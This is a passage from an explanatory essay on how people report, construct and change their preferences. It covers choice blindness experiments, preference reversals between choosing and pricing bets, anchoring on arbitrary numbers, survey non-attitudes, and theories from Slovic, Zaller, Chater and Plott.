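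The researchers ran the experiment twice with homes and once with real films. In the film version, participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights that best fitted her choices. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

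| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Participants who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home experiments relied on one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowers the averages only slightly. Guessing would have identified the right method about one time in six.

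Accuracy alone doesn't refute Nisbett and Wilson. They would also have expected people to report well on features listed in a table, because such features are noticeable and plausible influences. But if people were only applying general theories about how anyone chooses a home, a stranger should do just as well. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing new participants all of one person's choices and paying them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and method. For homes, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63, against 0.80 for the people who had made the choices. For films, it was about 0.32, against 0.57.

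The choosers evidently knew something that the observers couldn't infer from the choices. They may have remembered their deliberation, or they may just have known their tastes from years of experience. Morris and colleagues think that knowing their tastes is unlikely to explain the whole gap, partly because people with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

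They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. The average guess was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32. These experts seem to have generalized too far from the stockings study.

Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful did no better than others. The task was also easy in some respects. Unlike real flats, the imaginary homes each came with a table of nine scores, and nobody choosing between them had a prejudice to hide.

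In a student thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) used a similar design but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Each of 471 participants made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine features, then ranked the features by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the feature that mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random ranking. But 27 choices may be too few to establish which feature mattered most to someone. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed a large number to measure one person's weights accurately.

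People's general descriptions of their tastes are also poor predictors of their choices among real people. Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel found that men typically called looks crucial in a partner and women put earning potential first, but that these answers didn't predict whom they chose at speed-dating events. Describing one's tastes in advance is harder than explaining a choice one has just made, because people must know how they will respond to someone they haven't met.

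### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues used a card trick to test how people explain their choices. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes the trick. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces, each with a card showing the other face hidden behind it. She lays them face down, and the participant points to the face he finds more attractive. She slides him the hidden card and draws the photograph he chose into her lap. He picks up the face he rejected a few seconds earlier, and she asks him why he chose it.

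Participants in the 2005 experiment pointed out only 13% of the swaps as they happened, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi and colleagues, 2025), which disputes the usual interpretation. The rest of the time, they generally gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A man who had pointed to a dark-haired woman might say he had chosen the blonde he was then shown because he liked blondes. In interviews afterwards, 84% of participants said they would have noticed such a swap.

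Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. People show it when they are shown an option they did not choose, don't report the switch, and give reasons for having chosen it. Johansson, Hall and their colleagues later found it in supermarket shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea, and in people answering questions about moral issues then being debated in Sweden. The people answering the moral questions noticed only about half of the reversals made to their answers.

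When a man explains why he preferred a face he actually rejected, his reasons can't come from a memory of preferring it. Johansson and colleagues also report that the explanations people give after missing a swap are about as emotional, specific and certain as ordinary ones. This suggests that people may also put together many of their ordinary explanations after the fact, but it doesn't prove it, because a made-up explanation can sound the same as a true one.

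The finding has also made people doubt that the participants knew what they wanted, which is a bigger claim. The man with the wrong photograph may have known which face he liked better when he pointed to it. Forgetting his choice within seconds would be a failure of memory, and he may not have forgotten it.

### Noticing a swap and keeping quiet

Choice blindness experiments usually rely on participants to say when something seems wrong. But participants who suspect a mistake may stay silent because they don't want to accuse the experimenter, or because they assume they pressed the wrong button. Grassi and colleagues tested this possibility in two experiments with 64 people.

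In the first experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs on a computer and picked the one they thought had been rated more beautiful in a photography contest. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer then showed them the other photograph instead for five seconds before they explained their choice, while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants reported 56% of these swaps at the time, and ten never reported any.

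At the end of the experiment, before explaining anything, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special about it. Thirty of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures. The researchers then revealed the trick and handed out a sheet showing every pair. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, with few false alarms. Of the ten who had said nothing, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the pictures anyway.

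Participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, including trials where they didn't report the swap at the time. For swaps they didn't report even afterwards, the widening wasn't statistically significant, but it would have been hard to detect with only 16 usable trials from 11 people.

The second experiment, with 23 people, was closer to the original because it used black-and-white photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time. This time they could later identify only 29% of the rest, but their pupils had widened on every kind of swapped trial, including those they never reported.

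Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice swaps and say nothing. The first experiment supports them strongly, although it asked people to predict other people's ratings, which isn't quite the same as stating a preference. The results with faces support them less well, because people remember strangers' faces badly and many participants may have lost track of which one they had chosen. A participant could also identify a swap on the sheet without having noticed it earlier, if she saw the two pictures together again and realised she would never have picked the one she had explained choosing.

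Wider pupils don't show that a person was aware of the swap, either. In 2013 Johansson and colleagues cited unpublished data in which pupils widened only when participants detected a swap, and took this as evidence that the other participants were unaware of it. But Grassi and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Pärnamets and colleagues found widening on unreported swaps too. Pärnamets and colleagues attributed this to mental effort, whereas Grassi and colleagues attributed it to surprise. Either explanation could account for the wider pupils, but what people said before the researchers revealed the trick makes surprise more believable, at least for the colour photographs.

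Another set of experiments changed how much participants trusted the person running the study. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, showed 77 students 15 pairs of faces on a computer and swapped the chosen face in trials 7, 10 and 14. Participants explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth", or clicked another button to say they had chosen the other face. After trial 8, some of them saw a fake Windows error message and went for help. An actor posing as a researcher fixed the fault, either confidently or while admitting he lacked the skills.

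On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the bungling researcher reported the change, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a group that had seen no error. By the third swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

Marchant and colleagues got similar results when an actor in the waiting room criticized or praised the laboratory. The effect was smaller when 442 people online read a welcome message that made the researchers seem inexperienced or expert. In both experiments, low expectations made people more likely to report the first swap but not the later ones. Even then, most participants missed or accepted the wrong face.

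Participants seem to assume, reasonably, that researchers won't hand them the wrong card. If the picture looks unfamiliar, they seem more likely to doubt their own memory than the researcher, unless they have just seen him fail to work the computer. But these experiments can't show whether doubting the researcher helped people notice the swap or only made them more willing to mention it. Together with the work of Grassi and colleagues, the experiments make it likely that the 13% figure understates how often people notice, though they don't show that everyone does.

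### What listing reasons does

Trying to explain a preference can also change it. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, but those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less.

Experts may be the wrong standard here, since a student who enjoys a bad jam isn't mistaken about enjoying it. A 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues used a better standard, which was how happy students were later with a poster they had chosen to take home. Some of the students first had to describe why they liked or disliked each poster. Compared with the other students, they were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and they were less happy with their choice a few weeks later.

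Wilson's explanation is that people write down the reasons that come easily and then take those reasons to represent how they feel. It is easier to say what is good about a joke than about a painting of flowers, so the written reasons favor the funny poster. When the effect wears off, the student's original preference returns, but by then they have already chosen the funny poster.

Other experiments by Wilson's group fit this account. When people analysed why they liked or disliked some puzzles, their ratings poorly predicted how long they would play with each one. When people in steady relationships listed the reasons for their feelings, their ratings of the relationship were a worse guide to whether the couple would still be together six months later. Focusing on feelings instead of reasons brought what people said closer to what they did. The philosophers recommended a similar way for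 people to find out what they want, which was to imagine the thing and notice how they react to it.

Unlike the stockings study, the poster study concerns what people want. The students who chose the humorous posters either misjudged what they would be glad to own or briefly acquired a new preference. The result partly supports Charles Taylor's idea that putting a desire into words helps to shape it, though the change seems not to have lasted.

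The jam and poster experiments were small, and they involved things that students have little practice describing. Someone who tastes jam for a living may judge it just as well when she gives her reasons. The experiments also don't show that people should avoid giving reasons for choices like the traveller's, where the fare and the number of hours matter a great deal and are easy to put into words.

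### Does choosing change what people like?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have also claimed that choosing changes preferences. Jack Brehm introduced the standard method in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall, and researchers call the increase in the gap between them the spread. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they have done conflicts with what they think. On this account, people who turn down an attractive painting reduce the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so attractive.

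In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the method can make ratings spread apart even if nobody's preferences change. Johansson and colleagues set out the argument. Suppose Ann's true liking for painting A is 6 and for painting B is 4, but her ratings, like most ratings, contain some error. In the first round she happens to give both a 5. Offered the choice, she takes A because she likes it more. In the second round she happens to rate them accurately, at 6 and 4. The gap between her ratings has grown by two points, although her preferences haven't changed.

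The same reasoning works for averages. Write each rating as r = t + e, where t is the person's true liking and e is a random error that averages zero. Among people who first rated A and B equally and then chose A, the expected gap between the second ratings is the group's average of t(A) − t(B), which is positive as long as people tend to choose what they truly like better. The choice sorts people by preferences they already had, and the second ratings reflect those preferences.

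Chen and Risen tested this by moving the choice to the end. Participants rated paintings twice, then chose between two they had rated about equally the first time. The ratings of the paintings they chose had risen from the first round to the second, and the ratings of the ones they rejected had fallen, by about as much as when the choice comes between the two rounds. The choice couldn't have caused these changes, because people made it after both ratings.

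Researchers then devised ways of removing this artefact. In one experiment, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too fast to see. The screen showed only meaningless symbols, so the choices couldn't reveal an existing preference. The researchers then told participants which destination they had "chosen", and participants rated it higher than before. Some of these changes were still there up to three years later. Critics have objected that picking between two things one can't see barely counts as choosing.

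Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had controlled for the artefact, with a total of 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication of successful studies had inflated it. Chen and Risen were right about the method, but choosing still seems to change preferences somewhat. An effect of this size would be enough to tip someone who was nearly indifferent, but would usually be too small to make her love something she had disliked.

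### Liking the face one was given

The card trick also avoids the artefact, because the experimenter decides which face a person will believe he chose. In their 2013 study, Johansson and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of faces and swapped three of each person's choices, 120 swaps in all. Participants detected 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% while rating the faces. The researchers counted a further 13% as detected because participants said afterwards that something had seemed strange. Everyone then went through all the pairs again, with no swaps.

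Participants chose their original face again 93% of the time when they had received it, but only 57% of the time after a swap. Just after explaining an ordinary choice, they rated the chosen face about 1.5 points above the other on a ten-point scale. After a swap, they rated their original choice 0.35 points below the face they had rejected. At the end, when they rated every face separately, they rated the original choice higher, but by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.2 on ordinary trials.

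Looking at a face for longer may make people warm to it, but that doesn't fully explain why they changed their choices after a swap. Johansson and colleagues gave another group the rejected face to look at for ten seconds, without pretending that they had chosen it. These participants stuck with their first choice 78% of the time, against 62% in a new group whose cards had been swapped.

After undetected swaps, participants returned to their original choice only 44% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. But this figure has a problem much like the one Chen and Risen identified. People who barely preferred one face to the other were probably both less likely to notice the swap and more likely to choose differently next time. The 57% figure is safer because it covers all the swaps, detected or not.

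Johansson and colleagues suspect that people infer what they like from what they believe they have chosen. They doubt the older explanation, dissonance, because their pupil data at the time showed no sign that participants felt conflict. Later pupil findings weaken that argument. Some participants may also have noticed the swap, gone along with it, and later stood by what they had told the experimenter. Still, people ordinarily infer what they want from evidence about themselves. Katherine did so, with evidence no one had altered, when she was trying to find out whether she wanted a second child.

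People may not notice when their attitudes have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely agreed to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. Someone who says she wanted something all along may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

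The people in the card experiments may have had a real preference between the faces, but one that was easy to change. When nobody interfered, they made the same choice again 93% of the time, which would be surprising if they had no preference. Johansson and colleagues add that anyone who denies they had a preference would also have to say that half of Sweden has no real opinion on the main moral questions of the day.

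## How preferences are formed when the question is asked

The people who defended the wrong photograph had been tricked, but people also contradict themselves without any deception when a researcher asks about the same two options in two different ways. Someone who prefers one thing to another should also set a higher price on it, since both answers are supposed to come from the same preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found pairs of gambles for which people regularly chose one gamble but set a higher price on the other.

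### A safe bet and a long shot

One of their pairs looked like this:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both bets have an average gain of just under $4 per play, so neither is obviously better. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 male students to choose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later, they asked each student to imagine that he owned a ticket for each bet and to name the lowest price he would accept for it.

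The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of these students, 127 later asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and those ratings were just as high when they later reversed themselves, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

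These students only imagined the bets, but in another experiment 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel, after long individual instructions. They made each choice and named each price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

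An interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic published shows how consistently someone could choose one bet while putting a higher price on another. Asked three times, the student always chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He also priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was.

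A dealer could use the same money pump on this student as on the traveller with circular preferences. The student would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each round. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how the money pump works. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. One student said his view of the long shot had changed when he priced it because "it wasn't being compared with something".

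In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit psychologists' work on preference reversal as applied to economics. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. They paid participants, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but people still reversed their preferences. Gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas had done the same a few years earlier. In one typical pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet set a higher price on the long shot.

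### Weighing the odds and the money

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people priced a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down. The safe bet's $4 prize needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot's $16 prize needs a lot, and people don't take off enough. A choice between the bets offers no starting point like this, so people can compare the odds directly, and they often choose on that basis. The students' prices fit this account. On average, they priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below. Other students, asked for the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept, didn't overprice the long shots and reversed their preferences less often.

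Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, turned this idea into a more general theory. On their account, people give each feature of an option a weight, and the weight depends on the task. For a bet with probability p of winning an amount a, and otherwise nothing, one version of the theory gives the bet's value as:

U = log p + α log a

A larger α means the prize counts for more relative to the odds. In the formula, α can have one value when people choose between two bets and another when they price them, so the same person can rank the same two bets in opposite orders.

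Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes*, estimated both values. Their 24 participants made 100 choices and set 100 prices, knowing that one of these decisions, drawn at random, would determine their pay. On average, α was 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices. One of their pairs offered an 84% chance of $20 or a 24% chance of $70, each worth $16.80 on average. With natural logarithms, the formula gives these values:

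| | 84% chance of $20 | 24% chance of $70 | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, α = 0.77 | 2.13 | 1.84 | Safe bet |
| Pricing, α = 1.03 | 2.91 | 2.95 | Long shot |

When two bets have the same average payoff, the ranking flips at α = 1, so a small change in weight can reverse it. The size of the gap in people's prices is harder to explain. With these average weights, someone would price this long shot only about 70 cents above the safe bet. But when participants had chosen the safe bet both times they saw a pair, they priced the long shot $10.37 higher on average.

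Kim and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements. People looked more often at the odds when choosing and more often at the prizes when setting a price, as the theory predicts. This doesn't show whether people gave the prize more weight because they were looking at it, or looked at it because it mattered more to them at that moment.

One suggestion for why the weights change is that people give more weight to a feature that comes in the same units as the answer, so a cash prize counts for more when they are naming a price. Slovic describes an experiment that replaced some of the cash prizes with things like a week's pass to all the cinemas in town, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without risk. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, they took the earlier payment 74% of the time. When they named the smallest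 immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, they put the higher figure on the later payment 75% of the time.

When people choose between options, they may also rely more on whichever feature they consider most important, because it gives them a good reason for their choice. In another experiment that Slovic reports, two thirds of participants chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer lives more cheaply. Other participants saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

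### What stays the same

*Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* (Mellers, Chang and colleagues, 1992) offers a rival explanation in which people's underlying values stay fixed. It proposes that people value the money and judge the odds in the same way in every task, but add the two when they rate how attractive a bet is and multiply them when they set a price.

Suppose a woman gives the odds subjective scores of 0.8 for the safe bet and 0.3 for the long shot, and gives the prizes scores of 2 and 6. If she multiplies each bet's two scores, the long shot wins by 1.8 to 1.6. If she instead multiplies the odds scores by 10, to put them on the same scale as the prize scores, and then adds, the safe bet wins by 10 to 9. Her ranking changes even though she feels the same about the odds and the prizes.

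Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found this account consistent with their data and contingent weighting inconsistent with them. But those experiments compared prices with ratings, not with choices. To explain judgments about which of two bets is better, and by how much, Mellers and colleagues also let the weight on the odds or the money vary with how much the two bets differed on that feature. The two theories can both be partly right. Under contingent weighting, even the relative importance of money and rest to the second traveller depends on what the airline asks her. Under the other account, she already has settled feelings about $200 and about fourteen hours, and lacks only a settled way of combining them.

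A third experiment tested whether people's choices are at least consistent with one another. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a sure sum to the usual pair of bets. Suppose a man chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then has him choose between each bet and $5 for certain. If he takes the $5 rather than the long shot, he has overpriced the long shot, because he said it was worth $6 to him. If he prefers the long shot to the $5, and the $5 to the safe bet, his choices are circular, because he chose the safe bet over the long shot at the start.

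Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals involved such a circle. In the other 90%, people's choices were consistent with each other but didn't match their prices, mostly because they overpriced the long shot. Their choices may therefore reveal a preference between the bets that their prices distort, but the result doesn't show that choices are the better guide. People might consistently choose safe bets because the odds are easier to compare, not because they care more about the odds.

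### Slovic's claim that people construct their preferences

Slovic draws a bolder conclusion in his 1995 review. When people judge options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments, they construct their preferences on the spot instead of reading them off a "master list". They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, ignore what the options have in common, or think of a new consideration that makes one option easier to defend. The resulting preference depends partly on which considerations the question brings to mind.

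Preferences formed when the question is asked still have some basis. The student who priced his safe bet at 400 points three times in a row was using a definite method, and he clearly liked points. But before he was asked either question, he had no single answer to how many points better odds were worth.

The claim matters in practice to economists who estimate the value of things that nobody buys. To decide whether protecting a wetland is worth the cost, they may ask people how much they would pay for it. Slovic describes an experiment that asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% did both. A government's conclusion about which of the two the public wants more would therefore depend on which question it asked.

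Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore recommended that such surveys openly help people build a value, by taking them through each aspect of the decision and how much it matters. They wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". This seems sensible when people have no view yet, but a designer who works this way could easily override a view they already hold.

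### A price that starts from a random number

If people find a price by adjusting from a starting point, an irrelevant number might serve as one just as well as a prize does. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in their 2003 paper "Coherent Arbitrariness". They showed students various goods, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each item at that price, and then named the most they would pay for it. Students with high numbers offered considerably more than students with low ones, though everyone knew the digits had nothing to do with the goods.

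But each student's prices made sense relative to one another. Most students offered more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one, whatever their digits.

In another experiment, participants listened to an unpleasant noise through headphones and said whether they would hear it again for a certain sum, 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. They then named the payment they would need for noises of different lengths. Those first asked about 50 cents asked for more money throughout the session, and both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness because the first price is partly arbitrary but later prices are consistent with it.

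Consistent answers may not be evidence of a stable preference. Suppose one woman wants 30 cents to listen to a short noise and 60 cents for a long one, while another wants 50 cents and a dollar. Each sensibly asks for more when the noise is longer, and an economist who saw only one woman's answers would find nothing wrong with them. Yet the difference between the women might come entirely from the first number each happened to hear.

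Later experiments have made the effect look weaker. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, they found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of gambles. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

Maniadis and his colleagues also explained why a striking first result should carry limited weight. Suppose researchers test 100 surprising ideas, of which 10 are true. If they detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they will report, on average, 8 real effects and 4.5 false ones. Each positive result is therefore only 64% likely to be real. Successful replications by independent teams would raise this figure a good deal.

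The effect still appears in reviews that pool many experiments. Sangsuk Yoon and colleagues concluded in 2019 that arbitrary numbers generally influence what people say they would pay. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect on average, smaller than in the original study. It seems likely that people start with a rough preference, and that a random number can shift the price they name when they are unsure of it. For example, if a student would pay between $20 and $40 for a keyboard, a high number may only move him within that range.

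### Opinions from people who may not have one

Political scientists had found a similar problem decades earlier. In 1964 Philip Converse published an analysis of a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business, many people's answers changed from one interview to the next, with no sign that public opinion as a whole had shifted.

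Converse noticed that people's answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually revising their opinions, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse proposed that a minority had firm opinions, which they repeated each time, while everyone else answered more or less at random. The second group's answers are now called non-attitudes.

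Random answers can make a public look more opinionated than it is. Suppose 20 people out of 100 have a fixed view and the other 80 pick one of two answers at random each time they are asked. In two interviews, the 20 will give the same answer twice, and so will about 40 of the others, by chance. About 60% of people will then appear to hold a stable opinion, though only 20% do.

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, John Zaller argued that most people don't have a single opinion on most issues. Instead, they have a store of considerations, or reasons for taking one side or the other. When an interviewer asks them a question, they answer based on whichever considerations come to mind first. Recent news or the previous survey question can affect which ones do.

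Suppose the second traveller has ten considerations about long layovers, six against and four in favour. When asked, she thinks of three of them at random and goes with the majority. She will then reject the fourteen-hour wait two times out of three. If someone asks her again a month later, she will give the same answer 56% of the time, barely more often than if she had tossed a coin. Yet her answers come from things she thinks, and over many occasions they would show that she leans against long waits.

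Zaller's account falls between Converse's and the expression view. Before anyone asks, the traveller already has the ten considerations in mind, but she has not reached a verdict.

### No hidden depths, or preferences waiting for practice

The psychologist Nick Chater goes much further than Slovic or Zaller. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden beliefs, motives or preferences beneath their passing thoughts, and so have none to report. He compares real people to Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. Nothing beyond what Tolstoy wrote could settle what Anna wanted when she threw herself under the train. In his view, people who explain their own motives are likewise making them up on the spot, so quickly and fluently that they think they are discovering them.

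Chater thinks people improvise in keeping with what they remember saying and doing before, much as a judge follows precedent, so their behavior is not random. This explains how someone might order the same drink for thirty years without consulting any inner ranking of drinks.

Choice blindness supports Chater's view that people easily invent explanations, but people in the card experiments usually picked the same face again when nobody interfered. Chater can attribute that to memory, or to people reacting to the faces the same way twice. But on the theory that a desire is a disposition, someone who is reliably attracted to a face already has a preference, even if her mind holds no record of it. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call a preference, since someone with a flat mind who reliably turns down long layovers is hard to tell from someone with a stored preference against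 them.

The economist Charles Plott took nearly the opposite view, although he had helped to confirm preference reversals. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, according to which people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. At first they respond to an unfamiliar task impulsively. As they repeat the same kind of decision, with real consequences and clear feedback, their choices become more considered and begin to look like those in an economics textbook. With still more experience, they learn to take into account that other people are choosing sensibly too.

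Some of the best evidence for Plott's view comes from preference reversals. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals became less common in experimental markets. Slovic goes further and says that Cox and Grether, like Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu before them, eradicated reversals by combining repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment made 200 decisions without learning any outcomes until the end. In 37% of pairs, they still chose the safe bet twice but priced the long shot higher.

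John List, one of the economists who repeated the noise experiment, found similar evidence outside the laboratory. At sports-card shows, he gave people an item and offered to swap it for another of similar value. Inexperienced traders were strongly inclined to keep whatever they had received, as though owning it had made it more valuable. Experienced traders were much less reluctant to swap. Trading may have taught them what they wanted, or people who are less reluctant to swap may be more likely to become traders. But List also found that the same people tended to become less reluctant as they traded more.

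But people can become consistent without discovering what they prefer. A participant who keeps losing money because his prices contradict his choices can stop the losses either by lowering his price for the long shot or by choosing the long shot from now on. Either change would meet an economist's standard of consistency, so he can't learn from the losses which bet he really prefers.

Markets can create preferences as well as correct them. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated experimental markets tended to move their bids towards the prices they had just seen, becoming willing to pay more after a high price. They had plenty of practice and feedback, but they were partly learning what other people were paying.

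### Telling construction from error

People may answer unreliably because they have a preference but report it badly, or because they formed the preference only when asked. Anyone who relies on people's answers, whether to value a wetland or to train an AI system on human ratings, needs some way to distinguish the two.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried out the simplest version of the thermometer explanation on their own results. They supposed that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and that he sometimes slips when he chooses and sometimes when he sets a price. Their first experiment had these results:

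| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

If one calls the four cells a, b, c and d, reading along the rows, the supposition implies that

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

For these results, the right-hand side is about 0.295. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no mixture of true preferences and random slips of this kind could have produced the table.

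The test rules out only errors that are equally likely in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic point out that hardly anyone would price a bet with a $4 prize much above $4, whereas people can easily ask far too much for one with a $16 prize. A student with a definite preference for the safe bet could often reverse himself if his pricing errors were this lopsided. Collins and James (2015) argue that both the form of the question and randomness in people's choices are needed to explain reversals.

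Averaging helps to separate random error from the effect of the question. The earlier formula for a rating, r = t + e, included only a person's true liking, t, and a random error, e. Adding m, the influence of the method, gives r = t + m + e. When the person answers many times, the errors cancel out but m remains. If the averages still differ between methods, the method is affecting the ratings. The person may still have a true liking, just as bathwater has a temperature even when two thermometers always give different readings.

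Better evidence comes from giving people different starting points, then time, information and practice. If one group starts with high prices and another with low ones, and both settle on the same prices, they have probably discovered preferences they already had. If each group settles near where it began, its members have probably built their preferences around their starting points. The experimenter has to keep the groups apart, since people who see one another's prices may agree for that reason alone. It also helps to check whether people's answers predict more than their next answer, such as how long they keep what they bought or whether they would buy it again.

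Converse's idea of non-attitudes has held up only in part. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague survey questions, and that people's opinions look far more stable after allowing for the resulting error. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported him in 2008 by averaging people's answers to many questions on related issues. If half the variation in single answers is random error, answers from two years will have a correlation of only 0.5, even if the underlying opinions haven't changed. Averaging ten equally good questions raises the correlation to about 0.91. But the average measures a general leaning, such as support for a larger role for government. Someone can hold that leaning all her life and still have no view on a specific issue, such as who should own the power stations.

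Converse himself found that Americans' attachment to a political party was much steadier than their opinions on most issues. Preferences also look stable when people choose repeatedly among familiar things, such as breakfast cereals or routes to work, and soon find out how they like them. The same is true when one option is more of a good thing or less of a bad one. Even participants who had first considered a random number wanted more money to listen to a longer noise.

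The evidence for stable preferences is much weaker when people have to put a number on a trade-off they have never made, as when they price a wetland or fourteen hours in an airport. Practice could help the traveller, who may take many more flights and learn fairly exactly what an evening at home is worth to her. Someone deciding whether to have a second child won't get enough practice for Plott's hypothesis to help much.

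## Ambivalence and options that cannot be ranked

A person can know all the facts about a decision, think it over for months and still be unable to say which option she prefers. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose Hanna has offers from a law firm and an orchestra, and tells her friends she can't decide. She could mean several different things.

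She may be indifferent. The two careers suit her equally well, and she would happily toss a coin. If the law firm added a small signing bonus, she would take the law job and think no more about the orchestra.

She may be uncertain about the facts. She would prefer the orchestra if it were sure to survive and the law firm if it weren't, but she doesn't know how bad the orchestra's finances are. Looking at its accounts might be enough for her to decide.

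Hanna may be ambivalent, or drawn both towards and away from the same thing, if she loves the thought of arguing in court but dreads the hours. This doesn't rule out a clear preference, since she could be sure that she prefers law and still mind very much about giving up music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream instead of one of chocolate. She may miss the chocolate even if she clearly prefers the vanilla.

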